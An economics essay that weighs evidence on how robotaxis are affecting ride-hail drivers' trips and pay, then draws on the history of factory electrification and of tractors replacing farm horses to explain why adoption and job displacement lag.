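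In November 2026, Uber began testing its own robotaxis without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area, with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro. The cars are not yet in commercial service, but Gil (2026), in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*, reports that the companies expect to open one in the first quarter of 2027. Their original agreement was for at least 20,000 cars over six years.

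Chinese companies operate on a similar scale to Waymo. Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June 2026, and its quarterly robotaxi revenue had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $12.1 million, according to AutoTechInsight (2026). That is only about $67 per car per day, though many of the cars probably joined partway through the quarter. Pony.ai offers paid rides with nobody in the driver's seat in China's largest cities, but the fleet total does not show how many of its cars run that way. Baidu's Apollo Go reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo was giving roughly 400,000 a week a few months later, according to Quartz. Driverless electric taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

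### Trucks

Driverless trucking is far smaller. By October 2025, software had driven Aurora's trucks about 100,000 miles without human help, mostly with an observer aboard. A full-time long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so in its first half-year Aurora did the work of about two drivers. The company aimed to have hundreds of trucks by the end of 2026.

By late 2025, Kodiak had delivered about ten of the 100 trucks in Atlas's initial order. The trucks ran with nobody aboard, but on private roads, which have little traffic and few of the rules that apply on a highway. Kodiak planned to start driverless highway runs in the second half of 2026. Waabi, a Canadian company that puts its software into Volvo's trucks, planned to launch without a person aboard by the end of 2025 but missed that date.

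The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about two million heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers in 2024, up from the 1.7 million in Lemire's bet. Articulated trucks in the United States drive well over 150 billion miles a year. At its 2025 pace, Aurora drove about one in a million of those miles. If Aurora and its rivals soon had a combined 500 trucks, each covering 200,000 miles a year because no driver has to rest, they would still drive less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

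### How a fast-growing fleet can have a small share

Driverless cars do a much larger share of taxi work in some American cities than they do nationally. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) relays estimates from YipitData, a market-research firm, that in June 2026 Waymo took 15 per cent of the value of ride-hail bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 per cent in Phoenix. In October 2025 KQED quoted Mark Giarelli, an analyst at Morningstar, who put driverless cars at less than 1 per cent of trips nationally. Waymo's fleet has since doubled, so the national figure is probably still below 2 per cent. *A Record Number Of Uber Miles Are Happening In EVs* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that Uber's drivers made 207.4 million trips worldwide in electric cars alone in the third quarter of 2026. That is about fifty times Waymo's total in California.

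Waymo takes a larger share of bookings than the ratio of its cars to human drivers suggests. In January 2025, Daily Bruin (2025) reported one commentator's estimate of about 100 Waymos in Los Angeles and more than 100,000 Uber drivers in the county. He thought Waymo would need five to eight years to grow enough to disrupt them. In September 2026, Waymo had just over 900 cars, still fewer than one for every hundred drivers, but took around 15 per cent of bookings.

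Both figures can be right, because many people drive for Uber only a few hours a week, while a Waymo can run for most of the day. At 24 trips each, 900 cars make about 22,000 trips a day. If that is 15 per cent of the market, human drivers make about 122,000 trips a day, or little more than one for each of the 100,000 drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' main count of occupations misses most ride-hail drivers because it is based on a survey of employers and these drivers are self-employed.

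The full-time job is a better unit. If a driver completes two trips an hour, which is a guess, then a Waymo's 24 trips a day would take a driver twelve hours, so each car does the weekly work of about two full-time drivers. At that rate, 4,000 cars do the work of about 8,000 drivers, and 20,000 would do the work of about 40,000. These are upper estimates, since Waymo's newer cities are probably quieter and some of its passengers would not otherwise have hired a driver.

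Robotaxis can grow very fast and still have a tiny share of rides. On the logistic curve, the yearly growth rate is κ(1 − a), which is highest when adoption *a* is close to zero. If robotaxis go from one ride in a thousand to two, they have grown by 100 per cent, but drivers still have 99.8 per cent of rides. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's Californian trips grew by an average of 15 per cent a month up to the end of 2025, and so doubled every five months, a rate that no service can sustain for long.

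Growth of 50 per cent in the year to September 2026 is only about 3.4 per cent a month. The slowdown probably came from limits on the number of cars and the areas where Waymo could operate, and from the freeway pause. These limits could loosen or tighten again, so extrapolating either growth rate would be a mistake. If growth followed a logistic curve, a slowdown of this size would mean that Waymo had already reached about three-quarters of its final level in California, which is hard to believe because it won permission in August 2026 to expand across 18 counties.

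Forecasters disagree about how fast driverless cars will spread. S&P Global projects, according to Quartz, that they will make about 10 per cent of American ride-hail trips by 2030 and half by around 2041. If they eventually take the whole market, those two points imply a 10–90 time of 22 years, which is ordinary for new equipment. Giarelli expected them to have about half of ride-hailing in the United States and Canada within ten years. Reaching that share from 1 per cent in 2025 would require a 10–90 time of less than ten years. If Waymo achieves its planned fleet of 20,000 in 2027, Giarelli's forecast would look much more plausible than S&P's.

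### The jobs that robotaxis create

Driverless cars still need people, though few of those people do anything like driving. When a Waymo stops because it cannot determine how to proceed, staff at a remote centre help it. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four for every hundred rides. The rate per mile was unchanged from the previous quarter.

Remote assistance replaces very little of the lost work. If each stop took five minutes of a remote worker's time, the quarter's stops would take about 13,500 hours, enough work for fewer than 30 full-time workers. At two trips an hour, drivers would have spent about two million hours on the same rides. Waymo must also pay remote workers to wait for calls, so the real staff is certainly larger, but it would have to be about 150 times larger to match the drivers' hours.

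The depots probably employ more people. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), an interview openly hostile to the company, describes similar work through a contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots. Fortune (2026) reports that gig workers also earn money by finding Waymos whose passengers have left a door open, and that towing a stalled car can pay as much as $80.

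These accounts show that the jobs exist, but not how many there are. By the estimate above, Waymo and its contractors would need two full-time workers per car to replace all the driving jobs. A company that employed that many would save no labour and would have little reason to buy the cars. At least a few of the new jobs did go to drivers, as in the cases Landymore describes.

### What has happened to drivers' trips and pay

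Most of the evidence on drivers comes from Gridwise, which has records of more than 800 million trips. In January 2026 Gridwise Analytics (2026) compared drivers in five cities with robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with drivers nationwide. An earlier Gridwise report, described in The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, covered four of those cities. A newer report, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, tracks all five up to mid-2026.

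| Period | Measure | Robotaxi cities | National comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | San Francisco −6.9%, Austin −5.3%, Los Angeles −4.7%, Phoenix −3.8% | About +1% |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Trips per hour | −5.3% | −2.6% |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Share of online time with a passenger | −2.5% | −2.1% |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Share of the fare kept by the platform | −17.6% | +6.9% |
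| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Bonus pay per trip | +186% | +41% |

The second row, which is the one people quote, shows that drivers in robotaxi cities lost trips about twice as fast as drivers elsewhere. In Los Angeles, trips fell by nearly 10 per cent. Gross hourly pay fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco while it rose by about 2 per cent nationwide. According to Quartz, pay per trip rose a little in most of the cities, so drivers were waiting longer between rides. However, the share of time drivers spent with a passenger hardly differed from the national trend, which counts against the view that robotaxis were leaving them idle.

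The later figures are weaker evidence of falling pay. In San Francisco, the median passenger paid $16.95 in both spring 2024 and spring 2026, but the platform's median fee dropped from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, and drivers earned 16 per cent more per quarter. One explanation is that Uber and Lyft gave up part of their cut to keep drivers and passengers from leaving as Waymo grew. In that case, Waymo's competition reduced the platforms' margins before it reduced drivers' incomes. But quarterly earnings can also rise because people work longer hours, or because occasional drivers have quit and no longer lower the average.

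In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers worked less and earned less overall after Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise's October 2026 analysis, reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The platforms' share of the fare fell by only 3 per cent there, against 46 per cent in San Francisco. Waymo had about the same share of bookings in both cities, so something besides the number of robotaxis must explain why drivers did well in San Francisco but badly in Los Angeles.

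Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in a local market. Trips per hour fall when passengers switch to Waymo, but also when more people sign up to drive or trips get longer. Waymo chose its cities, and they may already have been changing differently from other cities. In Los Angeles, for instance, protests reduced ridership in the summer of 2025. With only five cities, one unusual market can also change the average substantially.

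Gridwise's records also come from people who are still driving, so they leave out anyone who has quit or never started because of Waymo. The number of drivers could therefore fall while pay held steady or rose among those who remain.

### Whether robotaxis take trips or add them

A Waymo ride takes a fare from a driver only if the passenger would otherwise have hired a driver. Darth Sahara points out that the ride may instead replace a bus ride or a trip in the passenger's own car, or be a trip the passenger would not otherwise have made. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tests this with e-mailed receipts from Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It compares 268 Uber customers who first used Waymo in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it.

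Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8 per cent among people who took up Waymo and by 13.2 per cent among those who did not. The difference is about a tenth of a trip per person, on an average of 18.6 Uber trips in six months. The Waymo users' total rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person. If these figures are taken at face value, Waymo took almost no trips from Uber's drivers and mostly added travel.

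That conclusion would be too strong. The people who took up Waymo were unusually heavy Uber users, and they may have tried it because they were about to travel more, so their Uber trips might have risen without it. Some of their Waymo rides may have replaced Lyft rides, which YipitData does not report separately. Early enthusiasts also take rides for the novelty, while later customers may just want the cheaper car. Still, these figures do not fit the assumption that every robotaxi ride means one fewer for a driver, and the estimate of 8,000 full-time jobs' worth of work should not be read as 8,000 jobs lost.

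In a survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, 5 per cent had used a driverless service in the past year and 28 per cent had used one with a driver, according to USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026). Drivers could therefore still lose many of their remaining customers, whatever the first customers to switch did.

Better evidence would require data on drivers' trips, hours and earnings in the exact area where robotaxis run, from before and after they arrive. Waymo's service areas have sharp boundaries, so a researcher could compare drivers who mostly work inside one with drivers who mostly work just outside it. Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026 with only a few dozen cars in each city, so there is still time to collect the "before" figures there. Uber and Lyft hold these records, but the public data do not yet include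 them.

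## Complementary investment and the electrification of factories

In each new city, a robotaxi company has to pay for depots, remote staff and extra software work as well as its cars. Spending of this kind is called complementary investment. It is the money and effort, beyond the price of the machine, that go into the buildings, processes, skills and software a new technology needs to yield much. For a factory owner in 1900, the machine was an electric motor, and the complementary investment went into changing the floor layout, the design of the tools and sometimes the whole building to get much out of it.

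American manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but their productivity did not start to grow rapidly until the 1920s. In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, David (1990) used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity.

### How a steam factory moved its power

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines through a system of shafts and belts, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes. The engine turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried power between floors through holes in the ceilings. Other belts ran from the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and from those to the machines. To start a machine, its operator pulled a lever that engaged a clutch or shifted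 the belt from an idle pulley to a driving one.

Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The whole network of shafts turned from morning to night even if most machines were idle, and turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or even the entire factory.

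### From one motor per factory to one per machine

At first, owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept all the shafts and belts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. This saved money for small workshops, because small steam engines wasted coal, and for mills that could get cheap hydroelectric power from a distant dam. The change required almost no rebuilding, and a shoe factory in Maine kept the arrangement until 1962.

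In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors for perhaps 40 shops. An owner could switch off the motors in an idle shop, and a broken shaft no longer stopped the whole plant. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so this saved less than 1 per cent of total costs. The larger gains came from rearranging machines into specialised shops, sometimes in a new building. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings, a layout that would have been very hard to power with belts from a central engine.

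Finally, manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, known as unit drive, and took down the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and build lighter roofs. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Those reports came from early enthusiasts, so they may overstate the typical gain. Much of the labour saved was in carrying materials between machines. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that such handling accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

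Unit drive also required the most new investment. Each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Toolmakers had to redesign their products too. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

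### When the power changed and when productivity rose

The horsepower shares below come from totals in Devine's longer report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, which also reprints the economist John Kendrick's productivity indexes.

| Year | Electric share of factory horsepower | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
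|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

By 1939 the electric share was 86 per cent. If it levelled off at 90 per cent, the 10–90 time was about 30 years, at the slow end of the usual range for equipment.

These shares overstate how far factories had reorganised. A motor that turned the old shafts counts the same per horsepower as one built into a lathe, and unit drive inflated the total because it required much more motor capacity. Nobody collected figures on which arrangement factories used. Devine concludes from textbooks, engineers' debates and the design of machine tools that unit drive did not predominate until after the First World War.

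The timing fits the surge in productivity. Output per hour rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 per cent in the following decade. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to capital and labour together, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. According to Damron, growth-accounting studies attribute between a quarter and half of the increase in the 1920s to electricity.

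### Why owners waited

An owner with a working steam plant could reasonably keep it even if an electric factory was better. Take a hypothetical steam factory that costs $80,000 a year to run. An electric factory with the same output would cost $70,000 a year to run and $150,000 to build, which adds $15,000 a year in interest and depreciation. Switching would raise the owner's yearly costs from $80,000 to $85,000, because the money already spent on the steam plant can't be recovered. A newcomer has to build a factory either way. If a new steam factory costs $140,000, or $14,000 a year on the same terms, steam would cost the newcomer $94,000 a year and electricity $85,000, so the newcomer chooses electricity.

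Between 1899 and 1919, electricity mostly powered growth in American factories and replaced little of their existing steam capacity. In the first decade, factories added 4.1 million horsepower of electric motors, but also 4.0 million horsepower of steam engines to drive machinery directly. Steam capacity was only slightly lower in 1919 than in 1909, and then fell by 40 per cent in the 1920s. David and Wright argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to scrap plants that still worked.

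Damron found a similar pattern in records of individual factories in North Carolina. Steam-powered factories were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, which Damron attributes to the money already sunk in water power. Owners of water-powered factories may also have had less to gain, because water power was cheap to run once they had paid for the dam and wheel. Corporations electrified more readily than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Some owners may therefore have wanted to switch but lacked the money.

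### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the standard calculation:

measured productivity growth = g_Y − s_K g_K − s_L g_L

Here g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, recorded capital and labour, and s_K and s_L are the shares of output that go to capital and labour. The accounts record a new motor as capital, but usually not a better floor plan or a foreman's new skills.

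Suppose a factory takes five of its 100 workers off production for a year to plan a new layout. Its output falls by 5 per cent while its recorded inputs stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 5 per cent, even though the five workers have created something valuable. The next year they return to production, and the new layout raises output to 10 per cent above its original level. Measured productivity rises by almost 16 per cent, because the recorded inputs leave out the layout. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises in a J shape.

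The distortion can be large and last for decades. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software, and estimated that American total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017.

Factory electrification is also cited as an example of the J-curve, but it fits only partly. Measured productivity in manufacturing grew slowly before 1919 but did not fall. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, which looks like the J-curve's dip. But it had already fallen by more than a fifth by 1889, when motors supplied almost no factory power, so something else must have started the decline. The J-curve also depends on investment that accounts miss, and much of the complementary investment in electrification went into buildings and machine tools, which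 accounts record.

The reorganisation behind the J-curve matters more for displacement than the curve itself. Unrecorded assets can distort productivity figures, but a fall in employment still shows up in payroll counts. A factory may even need extra workers while it rebuilds, before it can cut any jobs.

### Reorganisation or expensive power

Perhaps owners waited simply because electricity was a poor bargain. In the 1880s and early 1890s, steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power. Before 1885 most motors produced less than one horsepower. The cheaper and simpler alternating-current motor went on sale in 1892, but its speed was hard to vary. As late as 1909, 64 per cent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity made on site, so many owners who wanted motors had to pay for a generating plant too. By 1919, 57 per cent ran on power from utilities. David and Wright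 accept that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when utilities' rates fell substantially.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) tests this by looking at places where power was cheap early. Electricity did not travel far at first, so factories near hydroelectric plants had an advantage. The paper compares industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. Industries that used a lot of power were already pulling ahead near the plants by 1900, whereas cheap power should have made little difference for decades if reorganisation was what held factories back. By 1920, nearness to hydropower had raised output per worker about 10 per cent faster in an industry with high energy needs (at the 75th percentile) than in one with low needs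 (at the 25th).

Motors supplied only about 5 per cent of factory power nationally in 1900, so the result for that year is surprisingly early and the later figures deserve more weight. Factories near hydropower, where electricity was cheap, reorganised quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival they were using more capital, a different mix of skills and a wider range of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, without regard to location, they found the same long delay as earlier historians.

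This weakens David's argument without refuting it. The data cover whole industries within counties, so some of the quick gains may have come from new factories with no old plant to scrap. Still, the evidence suggests that reorganisation took closer to ten years than forty once cheap power arrived. Expensive power and immature motors probably explain most of the delay before about 1914, while old plants and unsuitable machine tools explain more of the delay after that.

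North Carolina's cotton mills support a mixed explanation. The share using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Damron found that hydroelectric plants helped only within about 30 kilometres. Manufacturers that electrified became more productive, but their extra capital and energy explain little of the rise in output per worker. They had not started running night shifts or making better products, so better organisation is a plausible source of the gain.

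Evidence from other countries gives David's argument less support. Ristuccia and Solomou compared the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Japan in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* and found no general rise in productivity as electricity spread. Across 108 British industries in the early 1930s, the link between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best. British manufacturers did pay about 50 per cent more for power than American ones in 1935, but if motors and reorganisation were enough to cause a surge in productivity, it should have shown up more clearly outside the United States.

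America in the 1920s also had unusually expensive labour. According to David and Wright, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. They think high wages and electrification reinforced each other. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), gives more credit to America's tolerance of creative destruction, because productivity rose across so many sectors. David and Wright take the breadth of the gains within manufacturing as a sign of electricity's influence, so breadth alone does not show which explanation is right.

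### Factory jobs gained and lost

Hours worked in American manufacturing rose by 25 per cent between 1909 and 1919, the decade in which electric motors overtook steam. They then fell by 5 per cent in the 1920s, while output rose by 64 per cent. At 1919 productivity, factories would have needed 72 per cent more hours than they used to produce their 1929 output. This difference includes labour saved for any reason, not just electrification, and does not measure how many jobs were lost.

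Slow adoption may have protected employment. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) simulate an efficiency gain that arrives either all at once or gradually. A sudden gain cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent immediately. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of 1 per cent, because producers have time to expand and introduce new products. The paper models artificial intelligence, but the same reasoning applies to electric motors.

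Fiszbein and colleagues estimate that electricity created more factory jobs than it destroyed, though the new jobs paid less on balance. The share of skilled craftsmen shrank and the share of low-skilled workers grew. Damron found nearly the opposite in North Carolina. Average wages rose in factories that electrified, and the best-paid workers gained most, which suggests that owners were replacing unskilled labour. The studies cover different places and measure skill differently, one by occupation and the other by pay, so both could be right. Neither follows individual workers, so they do not show how many of the people who had carried materials between machines were dismissed and how many moved to other work in the same factory.

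Electricity raised both output and employment in local industries with small firms. In those with large firms, productivity rose but employment did not. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms kept the savings as profit instead of cutting prices and selling more. An earlier study by Morin found that electricity sharply reduced employment in cement, one of the most concentrated American industries.

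## Capital turnover, running costs and the replacement of horses by tractors

Many factory owners kept their steam engines until they wore out, so electric motors spread partly at the pace of capital turnover, the rate at which owners replace worn-out or scrapped equipment. On American farms, tractors replaced horses. Government statisticians counted horses every year, and also colts, meaning horses and mules less than a year old. With both counts, one can date farmers' switch to tractors separately from the disappearance of the animals they already owned.

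### The turnover arithmetic

Take a fixed stock of machines that each last L years, with their ages evenly spread. Owners replace 1/L of the stock every year. If every replacement from some date onward is of a new kind, the new kind's share of the stock after t years is

s(t) = t/L, for t up to L

If each machine lasts 20 years, the new kind makes up a quarter of the stock after five years and half after ten. Every buyer in the example switched on the first day, so the delay comes entirely from how long the old machines last.

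Buyers rarely all switch at once. In general, the new kind's share of the stock is the average of its share of purchases over the past L years. Suppose its share of purchases rises steadily from zero to 100 per cent over ten years, and machines again last 20 years. The new kind then makes up half of purchases in year 5 but half of the stock only in year 15. In year 10, when buyers have stopped buying the old kind, three-quarters of the machines in use are still old. A forecaster who watches only the stock can therefore miss a switch that buyers have already made.

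Rubber tyres for tractors followed this pattern. The manufacturer Allis-Chalmers introduced them on new models in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. But in 1945 only about 72 per cent of the wheeled tractors on farms had them, according to Olmstead and Rhode (2001) in *Reshaping the Landscape*.

The formula can fail in several ways. Owners will scrap working machines early if running them costs more than buying and running new ones. If the total stock is growing, the new kind can gain share without replacing anything. And if the old kind becomes cheap enough, some buyers will go back to it. At least the last two applied to farmers choosing between horses and tractors.

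### From the plough to the whole farm

The first commercial petrol tractors, sold from 1902, weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and were good for little besides ploughing and driving stationary machinery. Ploughing was still worth mechanising. According to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, it took about 60 per cent of the power a wheat farm needed in a year, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for that job. These early tractors might replace the extra horses, but farmers still needed the rest of the team.

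The financial case for a tractor was weaker on a corn farm. Gross cites a 1922 study which found that an ordinary tractor could do 77 per cent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 per cent for row crops such as corn. The remaining work on the corn needed four to six horses, and five or six could run the entire farm, so a farmer who bought a tractor could have sold perhaps one horse.

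International Harvester's Farmall was a general-purpose tractor that could pass between rows of corn. In 1921 the company's executives voted to stop funding the project, but it survived on money that the company's president had set aside. The company built 214 prototypes in 1924 and began commercial production the next year. The power take-off, a shaft turned by the engine, let tractors drive the implements they towed, and rubber tyres made them useful for hauling, which horses had done. In 1934 International Harvester began selling a smaller model for farms that had only one horse or mule. General-purpose tractors made up 38 per cent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 per cent in 1940.

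Most of the tractor and animal counts below come from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report *Selected Machines and Equipment on Farms* (1960) and an earlier USDA survey. The percentages are Olmstead and Rhode's.

| Year | Tractors | Horses and mules | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,000 | 24.2 million | – | – |
| 1920 | 246,000 | 25.7 million | 4% | 11% |
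| 1930 | 920,000 | 19.1 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 1.57 million | 14.5 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 3.4 million | 7.8 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 4.75 million | About 3 million | 72% | 97% |

If the final level of adoption was the 81 per cent of farms that had a tractor in 1969, adoption took about 34 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of that level, which is slow for equipment.

When tractors overtook horses depends on the measure. Oppold (2025) gives 1954, when tractors first outnumbered horses and mules. But one tractor did the work of several animals. USDA estimated that about 3.5 work animals had disappeared from farms for each tractor in use by 1952. Tractors overtook animals in pulling power in the 1930s and in purchases of new power before the mid-1920s.

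For much of this period farmers used both tractors and draft animals. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor also had horses or mules, and in 1954 about a third still did. Attachment to the animals explains some of this overlap, but Olmstead and Rhode think most of it was due to jobs that tractors could not yet do. Most farms could not manage without horses until the early 1940s.

The share of farms that owned a tractor also understates the share that used one. About a quarter of farms in 1940 had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, and many of them probably hired a neighbour or contractor with a tractor. Studies from 1915 to 1922 found that at least 40 per cent of tractors did some work for hire.

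### What horse breeders did

Olmstead and Rhode treat the switch from horses to tractors as a problem of replacing capital, so they look at how many new horses farmers were raising. Raising a colt is like building a machine, because a colt takes about three years to become useful and then works for many more. It is profitable only if the grown horse will sell for more than it costs to rear.

To measure this, Olmstead and Rhode took a 1912 government survey of what it cost to raise a horse to the age of three, and used the prices of grain, hay, labour, land and credit to extend the estimate to other years. They then divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing one, a ratio equivalent to Tobin's q for a company's assets. When this ratio fell permanently by 10 per cent, the number of colts relative to the herd fell by roughly 7 to 9 per cent over the next few years.

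The ratio fell sharply in the early 1920s. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 value, after inflation. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) peaked around 1915, and by the mid-1920s it was typically less than a third of its level ten years earlier. According to USDA, the number of colts fell by 64 per cent between 1920 and 1930, from 1.6 million to 574,000, while the total number of horses and mules fell by only 26 per cent. The average age of the remaining animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

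By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of the new power that farmers acquired each year, except at the bottom of the Depression in 1932 and 1933. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that farmers' expectations had shifted to the tractor far earlier than one would infer from the number of horses.

Expectations may well have shifted that early, but farmers went on raising horses in large numbers. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture estimated that maintaining the herd required 1.3 million colts a year, which implies that an animal lasted about fifteen years. At that rate of turnover, nearly all the horses would have been gone by 1940 if farmers had stopped raising them in 1925. Instead 14.5 million were left, because breeders went on producing about half of the colts needed to maintain the herd.

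Tractors could dominate new purchases because farms were using much more power. Between 1920 and 1940 farmers added about 22 million horsepower of tractors and gave up only about 7 million horsepower of animals. Factory owners had also used electric motors mostly to add power at first.

The early fall in breeding had causes besides the tractor. Cities and mines had 3.45 million horses and mules in 1910 but 380,000 by 1925, as cars and lorries took over their work. Breeders lost those customers regardless of what farmers did. Colts had already fallen from about 9 per cent of the herd in the mid-1910s to 6 per cent in 1920, when fewer than one farm in 25 had a tractor. The yearly number of colts later rose by nearly a third between 1930 and 1940, even though the herd was shrinking. A forecaster using breeding figures in 1930 would have been right to expect the horse's decline to continue, but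 would probably have overestimated its speed.

### Wages and better tractors

Manuelli and Seshadri give a different explanation for why the horse lasted so long. In their model, farmers can rent tractors, horses, labour and land each year at the going price, and they choose the cheapest way to do the work, counting the labour needed to handle horses. No farmer is short of credit, needs time to learn about tractors, or has money sunk in old equipment.

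An invented example shows why wages matter. Suppose a job done with horses costs $6 in feed and upkeep and takes ten hours of labour. The same job done with a tractor costs $11 in fuel, repairs and rental and takes four hours. With a wage of w dollars an hour, the costs are

horses: 6 + 10w
tractor: 11 + 4w

The horses and the tractor cost the same when the wage is about 83 cents an hour. At 50 cents the horses cost $11 and the tractor $13, so the farmer keeps the horses. At a dollar the horses cost $16 and the tractor $15, so the tractor is cheaper. A better tractor has the same effect as a higher wage. If an improved model does the job for $8 plus four hours of labor, it is cheaper than the horses at any wage above about 33 cents.

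Manuelli and Seshadri used the prices and specifications of tractors sold between 1920 and 1955 to estimate how much buyers paid for features such as horsepower and rubber tyres. By this measure, the quality of the average tractor more than doubled, while its inflation-adjusted price rose only modestly. Real farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

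Given actual prices, wages and interest rates, Manuelli and Seshadri's model closely matches the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. When they hold only wages at their 1910 level, it gives about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. When they hold only tractor quality at its 1910 level, it gives far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. They describe rising wages as the more important cause, but this is hard to reconcile with the model producing roughly 70 per cent of the tractors without any rise in wages.

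Olmstead and Rhode also find a limited role for wages in their statistical analysis of state data. They attribute about 22 per cent of the rise in adoption (measured as the logarithm of the odds that a farm had a tractor) to the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to farm wages, and another 8 per cent to larger farms. Most of the rest appears as a general rise over time, which would include the effects of better tractors and farmers' growing knowledge of them.

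The close fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests it. More importantly, they take improvements in tractors as given. International Harvester did not sell the Farmall, a tractor that corn growers could use, until 1925, and the model treats that wait as a change in quality, not as a friction. This is reasonable for modelling a farmer's decision to buy, but someone forecasting from 1917 would have needed to know how long the Farmall would take.

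Gross objects that a single national measure of tractor quality hides the main obstacle to adoption, which was the range of tasks a tractor could do. Records from about a thousand Midwestern counties support this. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership rose about 4 points more in counties with 10 percentage points more of their farmland in wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up.

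The reversal remains after Gross controls for farm size, debt, government relief and other differences. Lack of credit is not a convincing alternative explanation, since about 80 per cent of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930 but only a quarter had a tractor. Corn growers had also not been waiting for mechanical harvesters before buying tractors. In 1940, 55 per cent of Iowa's farms owned a tractor, while at most about a tenth owned a mechanical harvester.

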